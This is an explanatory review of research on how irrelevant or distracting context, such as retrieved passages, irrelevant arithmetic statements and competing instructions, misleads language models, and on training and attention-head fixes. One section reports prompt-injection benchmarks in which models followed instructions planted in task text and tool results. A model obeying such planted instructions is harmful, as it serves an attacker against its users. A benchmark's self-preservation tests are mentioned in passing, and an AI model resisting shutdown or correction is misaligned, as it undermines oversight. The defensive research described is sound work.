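Language models often answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine fetches passages about the question and a program adds them to the model's prompt without anyone checking them. Some of these passages, like distractor sentences, resemble the question without answering it. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Llama 2 13B. Without any passage, the model correctly named the actor who plays Jason on *General Hospital*, but it got the question wrong when the prompt included a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett.

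A better search engine doesn't solve this problem, because the irrelevant passages it ranks highly also tend to mislead the language model. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were the most distracting, and that adding a reranker made the top ones even more distracting.

Retrieval also adds a difficulty that SQuAD models didn't have. A language model may be able to answer from its training alone, so when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, the best response can be to ignore them all. A model can therefore become more robust either by getting better at finding answers in the passages or by relying on them less.

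### How far models are still misled

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published NoisyBench, which adds distracting text to eleven existing datasets. The datasets cover questions with retrieved documents, reasoning problems, tests of bias and self-preservation, and customer service tasks that require tools. Each of the 2,766 problems comes in four versions: unchanged, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a distractor that a language model wrote for that problem. Lee and colleagues removed problems whose distractor turned out to help. The table gives their average scores for seven models:

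| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Written for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

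The drop of "up to 80%" in the paper's abstract is the last row's fall from 32.4 to 6.3. It belongs to a small model, and the way of averaging exaggerates it. These are harmonic means, which for n scores are

n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ),

so one score near zero drags the whole average down. The 8B model scored 0.8 on one of the customer service tasks. With an ordinary average, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or by 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's falls from 80.2 to 57.0, or by 29% instead of the published 38%. These are still large losses for models that were among the best available in 2025.

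The drop in score varies a lot between tasks and models. With distractors written for the problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. On another multi-hop set, Gemini fell from 84.0 to 33.0, while gpt-oss-120b fell from 77.0 to 72.4.

The 50-point loss on MuSiQue is hard to reconcile with *CRiT-QA*, where false chains of reasoning lowered the same model's score by only 3.1 points. The two tests build their distractors differently, which may fully explain the gap. But some of NoisyBench's distractors may also make the question ambiguous, in which case even a perfect reader would lose points. The filter that Lee and colleagues describe checks for distractors that help solve the problem, not for ones that make the question ambiguous.

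They also conclude that random text is enough to make models misbehave, and cite a test of social bias on which Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0 to 33.7. But their table shows that both drops came from distractors written for the problem. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Random text did have a large effect on the self-preservation test, where a random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

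Accuracy fell as the distractor became more similar to the question. This closely matches the 2017 results, in which AddSent worked best when it left many of the question's words in place. The models also produced more reasoning when the distractor was similar, but not when it was merely longer, so the extra reasoning was apparently about the misleading content. Giving a model a retriever and a calculator raised its scores on unchanged problems but lowered them on problems with distractors.

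All seven models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested much smaller models and found that irrelevant passages lower their accuracy even on questions whose answers occur in the models' training data.

### Training on retrieved passages

Yoran and colleagues showed in 2023 that a little training can remove much of the harm from irrelevant text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and, separately, on smaller sets of multi-hop questions. Each prompt contained, with equal probability, the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for another question. When they tested the model with passages retrieved for other questions, it did about as well as a model fine-tuned without any passages.

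The model had trained on this kind of passage, though, and such passages are easy to recognize. A passage retrieved for another question is usually about another topic, so a model can reject it without checking whether it answers the question. Rejecting passages by topic would not help with the passage about Jason Gerhardt. The model should have learned something more useful from the low-ranked results in its training data, but the test with random passages can't show whether it did.

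Yoran and colleagues also tried a filter that requires no retraining. A separate model checked whether the passage supported the proposed answer. If it didn't, the system used the answer the language model gave without the passage. With this filter, retrieval never lowered accuracy, but the filter also discarded useful passages, which lost some of the benefit of retrieval.

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, sorted misleading passages into three kinds. Some are related to the question but lack the answer, some are off-topic, and some are on topic but state something false. Adding such passages next to a correct one lowered the exact-match scores of six language models by 0.2% to 13.4%. Off-topic passages did comparatively little harm to the more capable models.

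Their training method prepares four versions of each question, one with only the correct passage and three that each add one kind of misleading passage. At every step, it computes the model's loss on all four and minimizes

L = L_max + w · (L_max − L_min)²,

where L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest of the four losses. Suppose the losses are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, and w is 0.1. Then L = 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8² = 1.264. The first term concentrates the training on whichever passage currently hurts the model most. This serves the same purpose as searching for new distractors in every round, but is far cheaper because the program only has to choose among four prepared texts.

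The second term is meant to keep the model from becoming robust to one kind of passage while getting worse on the others. But the gap between the losses also shrinks if the lowest loss rises, so the term slightly rewards the model for doing worse on the easiest version, which will often be the clean one. A robustness score based only on the drop from clean accuracy has the same flaw.

Fang and colleagues then added a second task, classifying the passages by kind. They reasoned that a model that recognizes misleading passages will be better at ignoring them. But the model can do this task using any feature that distinguishes the kinds, including differences in style that are unrelated to the question. Wang and Bansal had varied their distractors to prevent this sort of recognition. After the full training, Llama 2 7B improved under all three kinds of misleading passage. Since the benchmark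 uses the same three kinds as the training data, the model could have improved by reading the passages better or by learning to recognize those kinds.

### Does training on harder passages carry over?

Amiraz and colleagues' experiments come closer to testing transfer, because they trained Llama 3.1 8B on different kinds of passage and tested each version on every kind. Their most distracting passages included ordinary search results, passages written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and results from a search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's to find text close to the question but far from the answer. Some of the passages Claude wrote state a wrong answer as a possibility or describe a hypothetical situation in which the answer would be different.

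Adding a strongly distracting passage alongside the correct one lowered seven models' accuracy on Natural Questions by 5.9 to 11.5 points, while adding a weakly distracting one lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of the seven, lost the least accuracy from a strong distractor.

For the 8B model, training on the most distracting passages had clearly beaten training on search results only when none of the passages contained the answer. Splitting the tests by type of passage gives a more detailed picture. The table shows accuracy on questions for which one of the five passages did contain the answer:

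| Questions | Passages in the test | No fine-tuning | Trained on search results | Trained on the most distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search results | 63.6 | 68.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | Most distracting | 47.9 | 55.7 | 57.6 |
| PopQA | Search results | 64.8 | 78.9 | 72.4 |
| PopQA | Most distracting | 53.6 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| TriviaQA | Search results | 89.5 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
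| TriviaQA | Most distracting | 80.4 | 83.1 | 86.1 |

Compared with models trained on search results, models trained on the most distracting passages scored 1.9 and 3.0 points higher on such passages in two datasets and 0.7 points lower in the third. On ordinary search results, they scored 7.7, 6.5 and 1.8 points lower. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA, this training left the model worse at using ordinary search results than it was before fine-tuning. The SQuAD experiments showed the same pattern, with each kind of training helping most against distractors like its own.

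The distractors may not cause all of the loss. Half of the questions in the distracting training set came with no passage that contained the answer. For the search results, the published scores imply that this share was only about 22% in the matching Natural Questions test. It was probably similar in the training set, which Amiraz and colleagues built in the same way. A model trained on passages that so often lack the answer may learn to rely on memory. Training it on strong distractors with the answer nearly always present would show how much of the loss comes from the missing answers.

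Transfer in the other direction was better than the SQuAD results suggest. Training on plain search results raised accuracy on the most distracting passages by 7.8, 15.4 and 2.7 points. Some of this gain is probably general improvement, since the same training also helped on search results, and an untrained model may lose points just by answering in the wrong form. But search results already include some strong distractors, which are more varied than those AddSent's templates could produce.

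### Rewarding the right evidence

To train models for NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues built a dataset called NoisyInstruct. It contains the same kinds of distracting text as the benchmark, taken from other sources, and some examples also include a hint that helps with the problem. They compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given responses, with two forms of reinforcement learning. In the first, the model earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In the second, it earned another reward if its reasoning quoted or paraphrased the useful part of the prompt, as judged by a second language model. The scores below are harmonic means on problems with a distractor written for them:

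| Model | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Reward for answer and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The evidence reward gave the best average for all three models, including with random documents and random chats. Its gain over rewarding the answer alone was about two points here. Lee and colleagues report a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, with an average of 55.5. However, the eleven scores behind that average have a harmonic mean of 44.6, so the 55.5 looks like a miscalculation. The corrected average is still 6.5 points above the score for rewarding the answer alone.

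Jiang and Bansal's labels for evidence sentences probably helped against planted documents for the same reason. A correct final answer doesn't show whether the model found it in the right place, remembered it or guessed. Lee and colleagues also tracked how often a distractor misled the model's reasoning during training, and this rate fell steadily with the evidence reward. That drop is better evidence of improved reading than the final scores, because reinforcement learning can also make a model better at the tasks in general. For example, Qwen3-4B's score on competition mathematics with a distractor rose from 14.4 to 27.2 when only the answer was rewarded.

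These results differ most from the older ones on supervised fine-tuning, which only slightly reduced the accuracy of the pretrained networks of 2018 to 2020 but lowered both Qwen models' scores by about a third. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites abilities the model already had. A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD had only its skill at SQuAD to lose, whereas a few rounds of fine-tuning can damage a reasoning model's ability to produce long chains of thought, which it learned through expensive training.

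### Irrelevant statements in arithmetic problems

People can disagree about whether a sentence in a passage from a search engine is relevant. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, avoided this ambiguity by generating arithmetic problems from a diagram of quantities and the links between them. For example, a problem might say that the Arts Campus has three T&T supermarkets and that the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, then ask how many Zion Markets the Science Park has. The answer is four. A program can then add statements about other quantities, such as the number of markets on the Engineering Campus. These can't change the answer because the program sets the solution steps before adding them.

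The program also checks every step of the model's work. A solution counts as correct only if each equation is right and uses quantities the model has already defined. To keep the numbers small, all calculations are modulo 5 (only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 3 + 4 gives 2).

Without special training, the best models of early 2025 did badly on this strict measure. On five-step problems, Grok-3 Beta's score fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These scores are lower than the models' final-answer accuracy because one faulty step fails the whole solution.

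Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, in five versions with different amounts of irrelevant material. The table gives the percentage of fully correct solutions:

| Irrelevant statements in training | Up to 15 steps, none in test | Up to 15 steps, some in test | 16–22 steps, none in test | 16–22 steps, some in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.95 | 35.91 | 17.05 | 13.19 |
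| Few | 67.33 | 64.79 | 7.09 | 6.90 |
| More | 69.39 | 65.79 | 9.95 | 7.23 |
| Many | 82.30 | 77.95 | 19.86 | 18.57 |
| Mixture | 78.09 | 73.23 | 15.62 | 15.33 |

Irrelevant statements lowered the score of the model trained without them by 46 points. That model had probably learned a shortcut from its training problems, where every statement is needed for the solution. It could solve them without checking whether a quantity was relevant, much as SQuAD models could answer questions without checking whether the passage contained the answer. Training with many irrelevant statements regained 42 of the 46 points without lowering the score on clean problems, even though the problems in that training set all contained irrelevant material.

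Yang and colleagues conclude that training on hard distractors helps more than training on varied ones, since training with many irrelevant statements beat the mixture everywhere. Their other results give reason for caution. In the version with few irrelevant statements, problems of 11 or more steps contain none, so that training set is close to the clean one. Yet the model trained on it scored almost 15 points lower on clean problems than the model trained without irrelevant statements. The irrelevant statements are unlikely to explain such a gap. Something else must have differed between the runs, and it may also have affected the comparison between many statements and the mixture. The 42-point gain is too large for such a difference to matter much.

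The paper describes the problems of 16 to 22 steps as out of distribution. They are longer than the training problems, but the same program wrote their irrelevant statements from the same templates. The model trained on problems with many irrelevant statements also did well on those with few, scoring between 76 and 79 at all three levels of difficulty. These results don't show whether it would ignore an irrelevant sentence in ordinary prose. On the longer problems, the training added only five points when irrelevant statements were present. Yang and colleagues gained a further 5.6 points by generating several candidates for each step and keeping those that a second model, trained to spot wrong steps, rated best.

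This training may teach more than AddSent did. Some irrelevant statements are built from quantities that the solution uses and have the same form as the relevant ones, and the program shuffles the two kinds together. A model can't reject these statements by their position or wording, so it has to work out which quantities the question depends on.

### Marking which instruction to follow

In prompt injection, the irrelevant text is an instruction. Models trained to ignore such instructions have repeatedly learned positional cues, such as treating whatever comes first as the real instruction.

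Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, designed their training data so that a model could not rely on always following the first instruction or whatever sounds most like a command. LLMON is a notation for prompts that gives every instruction and piece of data its own label, and a separate block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. To many training examples, Shbita and colleagues added one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data, but left the naming block and the correct response unchanged. One example has instructions to summarize, count words and translate, and only the block shows that the model should count.

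LLMON reverses the approach of the SQuAD researchers Wang and Bansal, who tried to remove every reliable cue so that only the meaning was left. It adds a cue that is always reliable, because its delimiters are reserved symbols that ordinary text can't contain. The large gap between position numbers in *The Illusion of Role Separation* served the same purpose. This approach suits instructions because the person or program that writes the prompt knows which instruction the model should follow. It can't help with a distractor sentence inside a document that the model is supposed to read, because nobody has marked which sentence holds the answer.

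Shbita and colleagues trained two Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with conventionally trained versions. The first two columns give the percentage of planted instructions that the models followed on two public benchmarks. The last column gives the percentage they resisted in separate tests by IBM's security team.

| Model | Followed, in task text | Followed, in tool results | Resisted, security team's tests |
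|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, conventional | 100.0 | 99.2 | 2.8 |
| 3B, LLMON | 0.1 | 5.6 | 84.6 |
| 8B, conventional | 96.3 | 52.8 | 0.7 |
| 8B, LLMON | 0.02 | 3.1 | 79.8 |

The security team's tests come closest to checking performance on unfamiliar material, because they include attacks both like and unlike those in training. The 3B model resisted 90.3% of the familiar attacks and 79.0% of the unfamiliar ones, and the 8B model resisted 83.6% and 75.9%. Most of the protection therefore carried over, a much better result than when AddSent's distractor was moved to the front. General ability hardly suffered, as the average over six categories of benchmark stayed the same for the 3B model and fell by 1.4 points for the 8B model. When the harmful request came directly from the user, both models resisted only about a third of the attacks, because there was no boundary between instructions and data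 to enforce.

It is less clear how much the competing instructions contributed. They appear in just over 1% of the training text, while examples with planted attacks make up almost 5%, and the models also went through several stages of reinforcement learning. The comparison is between this whole combination and conventional training. Isolating the effect of the competing instructions would require testing two LLMON models, one trained with competing instructions and one without, on prompts that contain new kinds of competing instruction.

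When several instructions competed, the named instruction received 87% of the attention that went to instructions in layer 28 of the 3B model, compared with 38% in the conventional model. The two models were much alike until about layer 22, where the difference appeared. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the conventional model had never learned what the naming block means and could hardly have followed it.

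### What irrelevant text does inside a model

An irrelevant sentence can lower accuracy even when it contains no fake answer and shares nothing with the question. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, studied how this happens in five open models. They had the models complete phrases such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of the right word when another sentence came first. A logit is the score that a model gives a word before converting its scores to probabilities. Here are the changes for "Berlin":

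| Text placed before the phrase | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

A fall of 2.3 divides the word's weight relative to an unaffected competitor by about ten (e^2.3 ≈ 10). A sentence about computers did almost as much harm as a false statement about the capital. The sentence about France helped, although it most resembles an AddSent distractor. It serves as an example of the task for a model that completes the phrase from memory. In a SQuAD passage, where the model has to choose a phrase from the text, it could easily choose "Paris" by mistake. A sentence's effect therefore depends both on where the model is supposed to find the answer and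 on how closely the sentence resembles the question.

Kukreja and colleagues traced the effect of the irrelevant sentence about computers through the network. The information the model had retrieved about Germany was still present at the word "Germany". But the network also built up associations for the irrelevant words, and some attention heads (the units in each layer that carry out attention) copied those words to the last position, where the model forms its prediction. The prediction got worse even though the model was reading selectively, with other heads, which select words that fit the relation "capital of", mostly ignoring the irrelevant sentence.

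Much of the damage came from a small group of attention heads that Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads. Without the extra sentence, these heads attend mainly to the question and help to promote "Berlin". When the sentence comes first, some of their attention shifts to it. They then promote words related to computers, and their support for "Berlin" weakens because less of their output comes from the question. The copied words therefore compete with the right answer but don't directly suppress it. *Llama See, Llama Do* had earlier reported on models repeating words from their context, but the heads behind that repetition are largely different, and none was among the twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores.

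This suggests a remedy without any training, which is to stop these heads from attending to the context when the model forms its prediction. Suppose a head's output is P + U, where P comes from the context and U from everything else, and a is the share of its attention on the context. Blocking the context removes P and spreads the freed attention over the rest, so at that head the output becomes

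U / (1 − a).

If 40% of the attention had gone to the irrelevant sentence, the question's contribution grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Kukreja and colleagues chose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, using simple factual phrases. They left out heads that the models need for finding answers in helpful text. Then they blocked the same heads in four of the models on four other tasks and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

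| Task | Distracting text | Loss recovered, about 10 heads | Loss recovered, 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (Yang and colleagues' problems) | Irrelevant quantities | 57.3% | 28.8% |
| GSM-IC (school mathematics) | One irrelevant sentence | 58.5% | 27.8% |
| HotpotQA | Irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 29.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | Irrelevant abstracts | 63.3% | 35.9% |

Blocking twenty heads recovered less accuracy because the larger group included heads that also attend to useful text. If a model's accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, blocking the smaller group would raise it to about 51% on average.

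Transfer was much better here than in most of the training experiments. Kukreja and colleagues picked the heads using sentences on unrelated subjects, and the method still worked on distractors that share their topic with the question. One reason may be that the method never learns to recognize distractors, so it doesn't rely on cues that could disappear when the distractors change. It has to be told which part of the prompt is context, and it then blocks the chosen heads from all of that part, relevant or not. The rest of the network still has to choose between the right sentence and a similar wrong one, which is the task AddSent was designed to test. All the models were base models with at most about 8 billion parameters and had not been trained further to act as assistants, so the same heads may matter less in the systems people use.
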